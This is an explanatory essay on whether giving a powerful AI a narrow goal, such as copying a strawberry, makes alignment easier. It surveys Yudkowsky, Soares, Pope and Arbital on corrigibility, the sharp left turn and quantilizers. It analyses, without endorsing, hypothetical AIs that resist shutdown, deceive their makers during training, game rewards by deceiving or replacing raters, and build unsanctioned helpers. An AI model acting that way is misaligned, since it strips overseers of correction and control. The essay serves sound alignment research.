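# Does giving a powerful AI a narrower goal make it easier to align?

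## The question and the terms it needs

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend, and to keep pursuing them once it is capable of doing great harm. Suppose two AIs are equally capable, and both are far better than any human at science and engineering. The first AI's makers ask it to put two strawberries, identical at the cellular level, on a plate and do nothing else. The second AI's makers ask it to serve human values as a whole, including health, freedom, friendship and everything else people care about, everywhere and from then on. How much easier is the first AI to align?

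Specialists are less sure than most people that a narrower goal makes a powerful AI much easier to align. Most people's first answer is that it does, because strawberries are simpler than human values. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* is an entry in an online reference work on alignment (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that is capable across most subjects). A commenter on the entry compares an AI that carries out short-term requests under human checks with one that decides for itself what is good for humanity in the long run. The commenter finds it very plausible that the first is much easier to build safely, but leaves some probability that the second adds only 1 per cent to the real difficulty. The answer affects where a good deal of research effort should go. If a narrower goal removes most of the difficulty, developers should look for small, well-bounded jobs to give their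 most powerful systems, but if it removes only a hundredth, they should work on the difficulty that remains.

### The strawberry task

The strawberry example comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In a conversation with the podcast host Sam Harris, which MIRI published as *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI”* (2018), Yudkowsky asked for two strawberries identical "down to the cellular (but not molecular) level". His colleague Nate Soares set out the fuller version in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), where the AI has to place the strawberries on a plate and then do nothing else. Soares also explains what each part of the request is for.

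The task requires copying a strawberry cell by cell so that only a capable AI could do it. Yudkowsky chose a level of detail that is clearly possible under the laws of physics but that nobody can achieve today, so the AI would have to invent its own biotechnology. An AI that could do this could also do many other things, some of them terrible.

If the AI makes strawberries when it could have made anything else, its makers have shown that they can direct it. The goal raises no hard ethical questions, so they could not blame a failure on the difficulty of ethics.

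"Nothing else" tests restraint, and it is more demanding than it sounds. Yudkowsky listed some convenient ways to get the job done, such as building more superintelligences to help, preventing anyone from switching the first one off, and putting giant fortresses around the plate to push the chance of success closer to 1. Each of these would help with the strawberry task. In Soares's view, an AI that passes them up is either willing to let people correct it or very well attuned to a delicate human idea of inaction. The clause is impossible to follow literally, since the atoms and energy have to come from somewhere. A workable version lets the AI use whatever people have put in a room, or a football stadium if it needs one, and forbids it to steer the world outside.

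The task of duplicating a strawberry stands in for a single large job of about the same difficulty that people might one day want a very capable AI to do.

### Saying what is wanted and getting an AI to pursue it

Value specification means stating what is wanted in a form that separates good outcomes from bad ones. In an old essay, Yudkowsky shows how this goes wrong with the example of someone who asks a wish-granting machine to move their mother farther from the centre of a burning building. The machine could satisfy the request by throwing her out of the building, but the wisher also wanted her alive and unburned, along with many other things nobody would think to list. Matthew Barnett discusses the example in a 2023 essay, *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, and sets a demanding standard for success, which is an explicit function that gives the value of any outcome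 about as reliably as an ordinary person would. An AI that privately understands human values does not meet that standard, because it might lie about them or stay silent.

Aiming means getting an AI to reliably pursue a chosen goal, whatever the goal is. Aiming can fail even if the goal is stated perfectly and the AI understands it perfectly, because the AI can still act on something else. Barnett's essay offers a human parallel, in which instructions fail when they do not capture what the speaker meant or when the listener does not want to obey.

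Some rough bookkeeping shows why the split matters. Let S(g) be the difficulty of specifying a goal g and A(g) the difficulty of aiming an AI of some given ability at it, and suppose the two simply add up. Replacing a broad goal b with a narrow goal n then saves

[S(b) − S(n)] + [A(b) − A(n)].

The first bracket is almost certainly positive when the strawberry goal is compared with the whole of human values. If every goal is equally hard to aim at, the second bracket is zero, and a narrower goal only makes specification easier. In that case, if aiming accounts for 99 of the 100 units of difficulty in the broad case, even the simplest goal would remove at most 1 unit. But a goal with a natural stopping point might be easier to aim at. A goal that conflicts with how training shapes a system might be harder to aim at, which would make the second bracket negative and reduce the overall gain.

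S(n) does not fall to zero either. Arbital's *Goal-concept identification* treats even "give me a strawberry, and not a plastic one" as a problem, since the AI needs a concept that excludes plastic and poisonous fruit. The entry distinguishes this from the larger problem of finding a safe plan, one that does not involve mugging people for their strawberries, and from the much larger problem of conveying everything humans value. Developers who give an AI a narrow goal avoid most of that last problem, but they still have to convey the concept and deal with some of the side effects, the changes a plan causes beyond the goal itself.

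The philosopher Austin Spizzirri argues in *The Specification Trap* (2025) that work on goal content (what an AI is meant to bring about) cannot be enough by itself. The argument covers reward functions, written principles and learned preferences, and Spizzirri expects all of them to fail as systems grow more able and meet new conditions. Two of the reasons are that facts about behaviour do not entail conclusions about what ought to be, and that human values are plural and have no common measure. Both reasons matter for the second AI in the comparison but matter little for the first, because its makers know quite well what they mean by a strawberry.

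### Broad targets, limited tasks and correction

The best-known proposal for a broad goal is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), also Yudkowsky's. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* defines this goal as doing what people now living would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could think as fast as it did, and understood and controlled themselves better. The AI would act only where those wishes agree. For example, it would prevent people from being turned into paperclips, because nearly everyone would object to that, but it would leave pizza toppings to each person. Arbital advises against making CEV the goal of anyone's first powerful AI.

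It recommends that the first system be a task AI, which carries out limited jobs set by its users, each achievable with bounded effort, and then stops. The opposite design, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named a sovereign, uses its own judgement to pursue long-term goals in the world. An AI running CEV would be a sovereign.

Corrigibility is an AI's willingness to let its operators correct it, change it or shut it down. Most goals give an AI a reason to resist this. Arbital's *Corrigibility* uses the example of an AI that collects stamps. If someone changes it to collect bottle caps, it will end up with fewer stamps, so its current goal gives it a reason to prevent the change. *Corrigibility Transformation*, a 2026 conference paper, defines corrigibility more narrowly, as allowing changes that arrive through designated channels, and gives a method for building a corrigible version of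 nearly any goal without a loss of performance. If that works in very capable systems, developers could add corrigibility to broad goals too, and it would no longer be a special advantage of narrow ones.

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations an AI was trained on and those it later meets. Soares imagines a system that has learned, in video games, to let certain characters remove it from play, but that might not let engineers turn it off in a laboratory. Some distribution shift looks unavoidable. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons for pessimism, Yudkowsky points out that developers have to train a system under conditions where its mistakes are survivable and then use it where they may not be. He adds that a jump in intelligence is itself a shift, because it gives the system new options. The strawberry AI would also face distribution shift, because no training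 run will have covered a biotechnology that does not yet exist.

*AGI Ruin* also treats the CEV sovereign and the corrigible AI as separate approaches that fail for separate reasons. The sovereign's goal is too complicated to teach correctly at the first attempt. The corrigible AI's goal is simpler, but the AI must keep to it even though pursuing a goal ordinarily favours staying switched on. Yudkowsky rates the corrigible approach as the less hopeless of the two. On this account, moving from the broad goal to the narrow one replaces one kind of difficulty with another, and makes alignment easier only to the extent that the new difficulty is smaller.

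### Why capability has to stay fixed

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that plays Go better than any human, is harmless because it can do so little. As Yudkowsky remarked to Harris, it has no general model of the world and never operates in new surroundings. Its safety record may seem to favour narrow goals, but it is almost no evidence of how a far more capable system would behave with an equally modest goal.

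The same confusion affects most comparisons, since narrow jobs usually need weaker systems. Making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen is a narrow job for a robot, but a person with a camera and a remote control could make the robot do it, and anyone watching could see if it went wrong. The strawberry task requires cell-level copying so that a weaker system like this can't do it.

Arbital distinguishes two benefits of task AI. First, a task has limited scope, so there is a point at which the AI has finished. Second, an AI with limited tasks does not need to be as powerful as possible, so its makers could in principle limit its power to what the job requires, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself without limit. The second benefit may be larger in practice, but it comes from the AI being weaker, so a weak AI with a broad goal would share much of it.

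Yudkowsky gives a further reason to set aside AIs that are safe only because they are weak. In *AGI Ruin*, he writes that a sponge is very safe, but building one does not prevent somebody else from building a dangerous AI six months later. He concludes that the system worth aligning is one strong enough to change that situation, and that no system that strong is safe merely because it lacks ability. Even if he is wrong about this, the comparison must be made at fixed capability, because only then does it isolate the effect of the goal. At fixed capability, the strawberry AI could do anything the other AI could, but its goal requires less.

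### Four things "narrow" can mean

A goal may be narrow because it is short to describe, because it is limited in scope, because it stays within one subject, or because people can easily check whether the AI has achieved it. A goal can be narrow in one of these ways without being narrow in the others. The standard example comes from *Diamond maximizer* (Yudkowsky, 2015), which poses the problem of designing an agent that makes as much diamond as possible. Yudkowsky chose diamond because it has a crisp physical definition. *Diamond maximizer* scores a whole history of the universe by the total time that carbon atoms spend bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. This goal can be described in a sentence or two, but its scope is unlimited. More diamond is always better, so an AI that pursued the goal to the end would have a use for every planet within reach.

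Limited scope is harder to specify than it looks. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* defines a task as a goal that an AI can satisfy as fully as possible by working on a bounded part of space, for a limited time, with limited effort. It illustrates the difficulty with the enchanted broom from Disney's *Fantasia*, which Mickey Mouse orders to fill a cauldron. Suppose the broom scores 1 if the cauldron is at least 90 per cent full by one o'clock and 0 otherwise. To maximise its expected score, the broom maximises the probability that the cauldron is full enough. That probability never quite reaches 1, because the broom's cameras or memory might be faulty. If it is 99.9 per cent sure, another bucket might make it 99.91 per cent sure, so it keeps fetching water and floods the workshop, even though its goal seems bounded in every respect.

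Arbital's fix is to let the broom accept any plan with at least a 95 per cent chance of success, so that it gains nothing from further effort. But the rule still allows a plan that floods the workshop, or one that destroys the world at five past one. Limiting the effort needed to meet a goal does not limit side effects, which is why the strawberry task must include "nothing else" as a separate requirement.

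People who speak of an AI for medicine or an AI for chess usually mean that its goal is narrow in the sense of being confined to one subject. The goal can be confined in this way even if the system's abilities are not. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones, because what it learns from driving one carries over to the other. A goal confined to one subject can also need a long description. Curing cancer stays within medicine, but a full description of the cure has to rule out killing the patients and many other outcomes.

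Separately from these distinctions, tasks differ in how easy they are to check. A computer can check a formal proof quickly, even when finding it could use any amount of computing power. With the strawberries, a laboratory could compare the cells, but confirming that the AI did nothing else means looking at the rest of the world. Checking a result afterwards is also easier than checking a plan beforehand. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that if people can foresee every effect of an AI's plan, the AI is much weaker than they are in that field.

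### Five answers

Yudkowsky and Soares think nearly all of the difficulty lies in aiming an AI at any goal at all, so a narrower goal helps little. In MIRI's *What I mean by “alignment is in large part about making cognition aimable at all”* (2023), Soares calls this the "lion's share" of the problem. Advocates of task AI think an AI that does bounded jobs under human supervision is substantially easier to align than one with an open-ended mission. Some critics of the strawberry task think a narrow goal can be harder, because doing one thing and then stopping may be unnatural for the kind of mind that training produces. Barnett and others, citing how language models have performed, think these systems have already made human goals, including broad ones, much easier to convey than earlier writers expected. Proponents of shard theory, an account of how reward shapes a learning system, expect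 training to produce many separate influences on decisions, each active in some contexts, and doubt that a single goal, narrow or broad, is the right target.

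## The view that aiming an AI at anything is the hard part

Yudkowsky holds that the strawberry task contains almost all of the difficulty of alignment. Soares takes the same view in two 2022 essays, written with help from Rob Bensinger, a colleague at MIRI. In the first, Soares says people are regularly surprised that he finds the hard parts of alignment more technical than moral.

In the bookkeeping above, this view makes A(n) and A(b) both very large and nearly equal, and S(b) small by comparison. Soares thinks anyone who tries to write out the nature of goodness by hand will fail, but that developers could specify a process for working out what humans value, as CEV does, and leave the details to the process. The description of the broad goal could then be much shorter than a description of human values.

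### Why Soares expects no slot for the goal

Soares claims that the "lion's share" of the problem lies in pointing a powerful mind at anything at all. In a 2023 clarification published by MIRI, he rejects the reading that an AI has a slot for its goal, like the destination field in a satnav, and that the developers' main job is to put the right goal there before chance puts in a wrong one.

He expects the first powerful minds to be a mess of interconnected mechanisms, with no separate part that holds a goal for the rest to serve. These mechanisms will conflict, and the AI's behaviour will change as it examines itself and resolves the conflicts. What it finally aims at will depend on the details of how it resolves them, and its makers will not be able to predict the result.

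Developers could avoid this by building an AI with something like a slot whose contents stay the same while the AI reflects on itself. Soares thinks this would take real mastery of how minds work. He thinks developers are very unlikely to gain that mastery if they pursue whatever design produces intelligence, without favouring designs that people can understand and direct.

He does expect that by the time an AI is fully superintelligent, it will have settled most of its internal conflicts and will at least behave as though it had one particular goal. But by then it will not let anyone change that goal. Developers can change the AI only earlier, when it has no settled goal for them to change.

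If Soares is right, a goal that is short to describe has little advantage. A short description would help if developers could write the goal directly into the AI, but they can't. Soares presents this view as a correction of a misunderstanding and doesn't argue for it there, so the support has to come from elsewhere in his and Yudkowsky's writing.

### The diamond problem as first posed

The diamond problem was an early attempt to separate the two kinds of difficulty. Yudkowsky allowed the diamond-making program an unphysically large amount of computing power, which removes the practical engineering. *Diamond maximizer* explains that because diamond has a crisp definition, the designer should not have to convey complex values or rule out outcomes that score highly but that nobody wanted. The program still runs on a physical computer inside the world it is changing, so it has to reason correctly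 about itself, keep its goal when it modifies itself, and build helpers that share the goal.

Yudkowsky then simplified the puzzle again by removing the problems of self-reference, but a serious obstacle remained. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes it as connecting a goal to an AI's model of the world when nobody knows in advance what that model will look like. The designers may be wrong about what diamonds are ultimately made of. Even if they are right, they may not know how to find the diamonds in the AI's model.

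The entry works through an example. Suppose the designers know the physics of 1900, in which atoms are basic objects. They build an agent that considers many simulated universes made of such atoms, gives each a probability based on what it has observed, and picks the action a that maximises

Σ P(w) · D(w, a),

where the sum runs over the simulated universes w, P(w) is the current probability of w, and D(w, a) is the number of carbon atoms in w that will be bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms if the agent does a. The formula looks like a correct statement of the goal.

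But the real universe has nuclei and quantum fields, so none of the simulated universes matches it. The agent has to explain the results of quantum experiments using only classical atoms. The simplest way to do so is to suppose that an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and controlling the agent's camera. The agent then tries to increase the amount of diamond in the imagined universe outside that computer. It is unclear what the agent would do in the real world, but there is no reason to expect it to make diamonds.

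A person who learned nuclear physics would conclude that a carbon atom had been a nucleus with six protons all along. Arbital calls this step rebinding and reports that nobody had even a candidate formula for it. Rebinding also involves choices that the original definition did not settle. Once the agent knows about neutrons, it has to decide whether carbon-14, which forms the same bonds but is heavier, counts as carbon. The entry compares this to people deciding whether a chimpanzee, which has some of the mental parts of a person, counts as a person. The problem would probably arise well before any discovery in physics, because an AI would also face it after finding a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

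*Diamond maximizer* concludes that the difficulty of alignment is not due only to the complexity of value. Soares adds in his clarification that the puzzle was meant to direct researchers towards the problem of organising a mind around one goal. He therefore sees little value in training schemes that might make an AI care somewhat about diamonds in some contexts, although Alex Turner, a proponent of shard theory, has written a detailed plan for training an AI to care about diamonds.

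In the second of the 2022 essays, Soares ranks some goals by difficulty. Making diamonds is easier than the strawberry task, because "diamond" is a simpler concept than "strawberry" or "cellularly identical" and because a diamond maximiser does not have to be corrigible. Telling the truth is much harder than making diamonds, because a definition of truthfulness has to cover what the operators believe and what counts as manipulating them. But Soares thinks even the easiest goal on his list is far beyond what anyone knows how to do, and that a reliable diamond maximiser would be an enormous advance.

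The puzzle is good evidence that a goal can be simple to define and still hard to write into an AI by hand. It is weaker evidence about neural networks, which learn their concepts in training, because their designers do not write a formula over the internal representations. The dispute with Barnett is partly about whether such networks have made the connecting step easier.

### The steps of the *AGI Ruin* argument

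The fullest case for this view is in *AGI Ruin*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI. He would accept a powerful AI that completed one decisive engineering task with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He does not ask for proof of safety, an exact match with human values or good answers to moral dilemmas, and he thinks practically all the difficulty lies in bringing the chance that everyone dies below near-certainty. This standard removes the complexity of human values from the problem, because any goal that leaves survivors will do. He thinks people could solve the problem with a century and unlimited retries, but he doesn't expect them to get either.

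He then argues, as with the sponge, that the AI has to be powerful enough to stop other groups from building a dangerous one. He calls such a use of AI a pivotal act. His standard example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI, which he offers as a rough measure of the power required and not as a recommendation. In a written debate with Ngo in 2021, Yudkowsky estimated that the first developers would have between three months and two years, in the best case, before others caught up. This step rests on the claim that no weak system could do the job, whatever the complexity of the goal. Yudkowsky reasons that if a weak act were enough, people could perform it now without AI.

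Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, tested this claim with the example of an AI trained only to prove theorems, which he thought might become far better than people at mathematics without having any goals in the world. Yudkowsky conceded that a fairly shallow system might prove a hard theorem, and that if a computer-checkable proof could save the world, building such a system would immediately become the obvious line of research. But he did not believe that any proof could save the world. AI systems have since made great progress in mathematics, which his position did not rule out. It is still unclear whether a task confined to mathematics could be a pivotal act.

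The next step in the argument is the distribution shift between safe training and dangerous use. Developers cannot risk a thousand failed attempts at the pivotal act, and some problems may not show up early. For instance, an AI will not behave well in order to deceive its makers until it is capable enough to think of doing so. Yudkowsky guesses that about half of the alignment problems of superintelligence would first appear after that one. In a later essay, *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Soares compares this to testing a future dictator by making him mock dictator of a town, where the townspeople can still beat him up. The test does not show what he would do with an army. An AI built to copy strawberries would face the same shift as one built to serve humanity, and its simpler goal would not make the early tests more informative.

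Even in familiar conditions, training may not give the AI the intended goal. Yudkowsky argues that when developers train hard on an exact loss function, the numerical score that training tries to lower, the AI does not necessarily adopt that function as its goal. It only has to contain something that scores well during training. He adds that developers have no general way to install a particular inner property or verify that it is there, because training responds only to outward behaviour. He expects the same failure even when the loss function is very simple, so this part of his argument does not depend on the goal being complex. Soares expects the AI to care about odd correlates of the training signal, much as people came to like ice cream frozen but not melted.

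The last obstacle is that training works on sensor readings and rewards, while the things developers care about are in the outside world. Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* describes an AI meant to find gloves. If it learns the goal "images that look like gloves", it can succeed by showing its own webcam a picture of a glove on a monitor. Rewards from people have the same weakness, since a capable AI could obtain them by deceiving or replacing the people who give them. Yudkowsky writes that nobody knows a function of webcam input that is high only in worlds that are safe for those outside the camera's view. This problem does not depend on how complicated the goal is, because strawberries and human happiness are both in the outside world.

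Part of the same argument seems to favour narrow goals more than Yudkowsky allows. He points out that human raters make systematic errors, and that an AI that learns perfectly from their ratings will learn the errors too. But a laboratory can compare the cells of two strawberries without relying on anyone's opinion, whereas ratings may be the only available measure of how well an AI serves human values. A goal that is easy to check would avoid some of these errors, although this advantage covers only the copying half of the strawberry task.

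Yudkowsky objects to CEV partly because it is complex, but his objection to corrigibility doesn't depend on complexity. He compares teaching corrigibility to taking a system that has learned the general rules of arithmetic and training it to believe that 222 + 222 = 555. The system might give that answer on the problems it was trained on, but would probably lose the exception on new ones. Accepting shutdown is an exception of this kind for an AI that has learned how to achieve goals in general. It takes only a few words to describe, but on this account it is hard to teach because it conflicts with everything else the AI has learned.

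If these steps are correct, aiming an AI at a narrow goal involves most of the same obstacles as aiming it at a broad one. The steps do not show how large those obstacles are, so they cannot establish that aiming accounts for 99% of the difficulty rather than, say, 60%. Yudkowsky supports the steps mainly with general reasoning and one historical case, human evolution.

### The sharp left turn and the evolution analogy

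Soares uses evolution to support a prediction he calls the sharp left turn. He expects that an AI will at some point begin to work in fields far from its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, well enough that it could threaten the whole world. He predicts that its alignment will not carry over to the new conditions as its abilities do.

His example is the video-game system described earlier, which a fictional company trains to accept removal from play. The company also trains it to pursue objectives stated in English, to refrain from strip-mining in Minecraft and to give good answers to moral dilemmas. The training goes well, and the staff conclude that alignment is easy. Then the AI suddenly becomes much more capable. It still doesn't convince itself that bad situations are unlikely, which it was trained not to do, because accurate beliefs are useful everywhere. But it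 no longer accepts shutdown, because shutdown would now prevent it from doing whatever it is trying to do.

On this view, an AI with a false belief makes wrong predictions, and training corrects the belief. Many different tasks therefore teach the same lessons about how to think well. But the purpose the AI uses those lessons for is, in Soares's terms, a free parameter. If an AI's goal agrees with the intended one in every training situation and differs from it elsewhere, nothing in training corrects it. This applies to a strawberry goal as much as to any other, although training may still be more likely to produce some goals than others.

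Evolution is supposed to be an example of this process. Natural selection favoured organisms for one thing, inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how successfully an organism passes on its genes, including through its relatives. Early humans ate because they were hungry and had sex because they enjoyed it, and in their surroundings both usually increased fitness. When humans became able to understand fitness and pursue it deliberately, they did not, and they invented contraception. The example is relevant to narrow goals because fitness is a simple target. The complexity of human values cannot explain why evolution did not produce creatures that pursue fitness, since evolution was never selecting for human values.

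The main objection is that evolution and AI training are too different for one to predict the other. Quintin Pope's *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023) makes this objection. Evolution adjusts genes once per generation, while each brain learns throughout its life. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, but in most species nearly everything it has learned is lost when the animal dies. Human culture passed some of that learning on. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would have advanced about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution. That explains the sudden rise in human ability. Pope thinks AI developers have no similar untapped source of progress, because they already put most of their computing power into training a single large model.

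Pope also rejects the evolutionary evidence about goals, because each person learns afresh from rewards and experience in their own surroundings. On this view, people today are the product of a new training run in different conditions, not a system trained in prehistoric Africa and then moved to the modern world. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* similarly objects that training a model for a particular task is more like breeding than natural selection, because a breeder has a result in mind and can inspect each generation.

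Yudkowsky and Soares accept that natural selection differs from gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they note that natural selection had to fit its results into a genome of about 750 megabytes, while gradient descent directly adjusts every one of a model's billions or trillions of parameters. They think this makes matters worse. A small genome had no room for a complete guide to when lying is useful, so evolution sometimes took the simpler course of making people who cared about honesty. Gradient descent has much more room and so less need for that shortcut. This is a reason to doubt that AIs will turn out kind in the way some humans did, but it does not answer Pope's point that the human case may be no evidence of how far an AI's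 goals will stray from its training.

Pope allows that AI ability could rise rapidly, possibly because AI systems contribute to AI research, but he expects existing alignment methods to keep working if it does. He lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent improvements in capability, and expects none of the improvements to interfere catastrophically with any of the techniques. The list is some evidence that advances in capability do not always break alignment methods. But people made all eleven improvements, and none produced a system able to overpower its makers, so they do not test the case that worries Soares.

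*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor analogy and offers a story instead. An imaginary designer called Ev builds humans 100,000 years ago. She wants them to have high genetic fitness and gives them sensible drives, such as a liking for sugar and an aversion to injury. She tests them in Africa, leaves, and returns today to find ice cream, video games and birth control. Her drives are still there, but people kept having ideas, keeping the good ones and building on them, until they had created a world her tests did not cover. An AI that could do the same would keep moving itself away from the conditions it was trained in.

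The review also gives the optimists' reply that knowing what people want is usually easier than knowing how to achieve it. Someone with no idea how to make a super-plague can still be firmly against making one. An AI robustly motivated to be helpful could apply that motive to inventions nobody had thought of, and its makers, unlike Ev, could watch it and correct it along the way. The review is still mostly pessimistic, on the grounds that people probably couldn't keep up with the AI's discoveries and the motive probably wouldn't survive them.

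The evolution analogy still shows that selecting for a very simple target can produce capable minds that do not pursue that target, because this has happened at least once. But evolution is a single case and works by a different mechanism from gradient descent, so the analogy cannot support the confidence with which Soares and Yudkowsky use it to predict what gradient descent will do.

### Why this view still prefers a limited task

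Neither Soares nor Yudkowsky concludes that developers may as well give their first powerful AI a broad goal. Soares calls CEV prohibitively difficult for a first system. He recommends simple, limited goals that end the period of greatest danger. People would then hand the longer-term future to some process that can reliably aim minds at the right thing. In the follow-up essay, he grants that corrigibility is plausibly a lot easier to get than a CEV sovereign, because some directions are simpler to conceive of than others. He adds that this does not help anyone find out which direction an AI is pointing in after its abilities jump.

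Yudkowsky told Ngo that he wanted the least dangerous, most easily aligned pivotal act. He expected the first workable solution, if there ever was one, to consist 98 per cent of keeping the AI from thinking about dangerous subjects that the job did not require. Soares also argues, in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, that any theory of how an AI thinks will be untested in the conditions that matter most, and that a smaller task puts less strain on the theory. Similarly, Newton's mechanics is good enough to put a satellite into orbit but not to send a payload to a distant planet at close to the speed of light.

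Part of this advantage comes from using less of the AI's ability, and a comparison that holds capability fixed excludes that part. The rest comes from the goal itself, so even on this view a narrower goal makes alignment somewhat easier. Yudkowsky does not think it helps enough. In *AGI Ruin* he calls even the corrigible approach "lethally unworkable".

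## The view that a limited task is easier to align

The best-known case for building a task AI first also comes from Yudkowsky, who made it on Arbital some years before *AGI Ruin*. A task AI's jobs end and its power can be limited, and he gave two other reasons why it might be easier to make safe than a sovereign. It can ask its users what they want before and during a job, and describing a safe way to do one job may be simpler than describing everything of value.

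Yudkowsky thought these advantages might turn an "impossibly difficult" problem into an "insanely difficult" one while leaving the AI strong enough for a pivotal act. In a discussion below the entry with Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, he put the chance that a sovereign is a lot harder to build at more than 50 per cent. He is also the commenter who thought the extra difficulty might be only 1 per cent, so he didn't rule out that nearly all the difficulty lies in aiming the AI.

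He thought a drawback of task AIs was that their users would be tempted to abuse their position for as long as the AI ran, whereas the makers of a sovereign would face that temptation mainly while building it. He also advised researchers to think about sovereigns first, list every problem they find, and then check which ones a task AI makes easier, because researchers who start with tasks may overlook some of the problems.

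### Which advantages come from the goal

Asking users questions is a form of supervision, and the makers of a sovereign could have it consult people too. Christiano doubted that the questions add much safety. He imagined an AI that usually predicts a person's answer and acts on the prediction, and asks only occasionally. It would fail disastrously only if it predicted wrongly or if an AI that always asks would also have failed. He expected most wrong predictions to be harmless, since an AI doesn't need a subtle grasp of human values to predict that he wouldn't order his own death. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful search for proposals people would approve might find one that kills them but that they approve by mistake.

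If two AIs are equally capable, limited power can't make the one with the narrower goal easier to align. But its goal would still differ from the other's in having an end point and a simpler description.

Arbital's *Minimality principle* argues for limiting the power of the first advanced AI because any extra power adds danger. Its makers should therefore choose the least dangerous plan that prevents later AIs from destroying the world. That is the plan that requires the least dangerous thinking from the AI, even if another plan has fewer steps that look risky. For example, a plan that uses hazardous chemistry might be safer than one that relies on persuasion, because persuasion requires the AI to model human minds in detail.

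The same principle applies to the AI's internal searches. If it is dangerous for an AI to search every subject it knows for ways to reach a goal, the AI should search within one subject for most of its routine work. Wider searches should be rare and visible to the programmers, who would have to permit each one and check the results before the work continued.

Some of this benefit remains even when the AI is just as capable, because two AIs with the same abilities may use them to different degrees. A job that needs only chemistry gives an AI less reason to think about its operators. But this helps only if the AI does not use abilities the job doesn't require, and a narrow goal does not ensure that.

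### Why a modest goal can drive extreme effort

Soares distinguishes two mistakes in the example of Mickey Mouse's broom, which keeps fetching water even when it is 99.9 per cent sure that the cauldron is full. First, Mickey's scoring rule leaves out nearly everything else he cares about, such as a dry floor. Second, he tells the broom to maximise its expected score, which makes a bounded job open-ended. An omission that would hardly matter in a quick job can then do great damage, because a maximiser will often push whatever the score leaves out to an extreme.

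Mickey cannot simply switch the broom off, because the broom is less likely to fill the cauldron if it stops, and so has a reason to resist. Soares considers giving it a second goal, being suspended, that replaces the first when someone presses a button. The broom would then try to cause or prevent the button press, depending on which goal it expected to score better on. If the designers adjust the scores so that the broom expects the same score either way, it no longer interferes with the button, but it acts as though nobody will ever press it. It would accept an update that deleted the button's code, or build helpers that ignored the button.

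Arbital's *Mild optimization* explains a further weakness of the rule that accepts any plan with a 95 per cent chance of success. A plan with a 99.999999 per cent chance also passes, so the AI may rewrite itself as a maximiser or build one to do the job, much as people automate a chore to save effort. Every part of the AI also needs a limit, because a broom with a modest main goal could still contain a process that tries to save as much computer memory as possible.

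The 95 per cent rule was supposed to produce mild optimisation. If someone asks a mildly optimising AI for one pink car, it paints one car pink and stops. Telling an AI to keep its side effects small does not make it optimise mildly, because a maximiser might go to great lengths to reduce those effects in the twentieth decimal place. Yudkowsky wanted to combine a small, achievable goal with low impact and mild optimisation because each guards against failures that the others allow.

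### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, proposed a formal version of mild optimisation called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that the designers begin with a base distribution γ, which might contain the actions a person could take in the AI's place, weighted by how likely the person is to take each one. The AI ranks these actions by how well it expects each to serve its goal, then picks at random, using the same weights, from the top fraction q. With q = 0.01 it picks from the best 1 per cent. With q = 1 it only imitates the person, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser.

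Ties aside, each action in the top fraction has probability γ(a)/q, and all other actions have probability zero. For every action a, therefore,

P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q.

Let c(a) be any harm the action does that the designers forgot to include in the goal, measured as zero or more. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding over all the actions gives

expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from the base behaviour.

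The designers only need reason to believe that the base behaviour does little harm on average. They do not have to know what c is.

Suppose skilled people doing a certain job cause a disaster once in a million attempts and succeed once in 50. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 that ranks the actions correctly will succeed every time, because the best 1 per cent are all successes. Its chance of causing a disaster is at most 0.000001/0.01, or one in ten thousand. This limit is 100 times the human rate, but it holds even if every disastrous action scores well.

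No person, however, can copy a strawberry cell by cell. Suppose that an action drawn from the base distribution would succeed once in a trillion times. The inequality limits good outcomes as well as bad ones, so with q = 0.01 the AI would succeed at most once in ten billion attempts. To succeed reliably, it needs a q of about one in a trillion. The bound on the probability of disaster is then one in a million multiplied by a trillion, which is a million. This is no limit at all, since a probability can't exceed 1.

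The guarantee is therefore useful only when disaster is much rarer than success in the base distribution. Designers could choose a base distribution in which strawberry copying is common, perhaps one made of another AI's plans, but they would then need a separate reason to think those plans were safe.

The bound holds for broad goals too, so a narrow goal helps only if it can be reached with a fairly large q. An AI with q = 0.01 makes much less use of its intelligence than a maximiser does. Choosing from the top 1 per cent takes about 7 bits of selection (seven halvings of the set of options), while finding one plan in a trillion takes about 40. The guarantee is therefore strongest for jobs that people can nearly do already, and it is not evidence that a feat far beyond human ability becomes safe because its goal is modest.

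Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee further. If the AI quantilizes two decisions separately with q = 1/8, expected harm can be multiplied by up to 64, compared with up to 8 if it quantilizes them as a single choice. With q = 1/2, 40 separate decisions can multiply expected harm by more than a trillion. In one thought experiment, an AI buys or sells a single share each minute, and another computer records the trades as ones and zeros and eventually runs the record as a program. Each trade is ordinary, but the full record could be the code of a dangerous AI.

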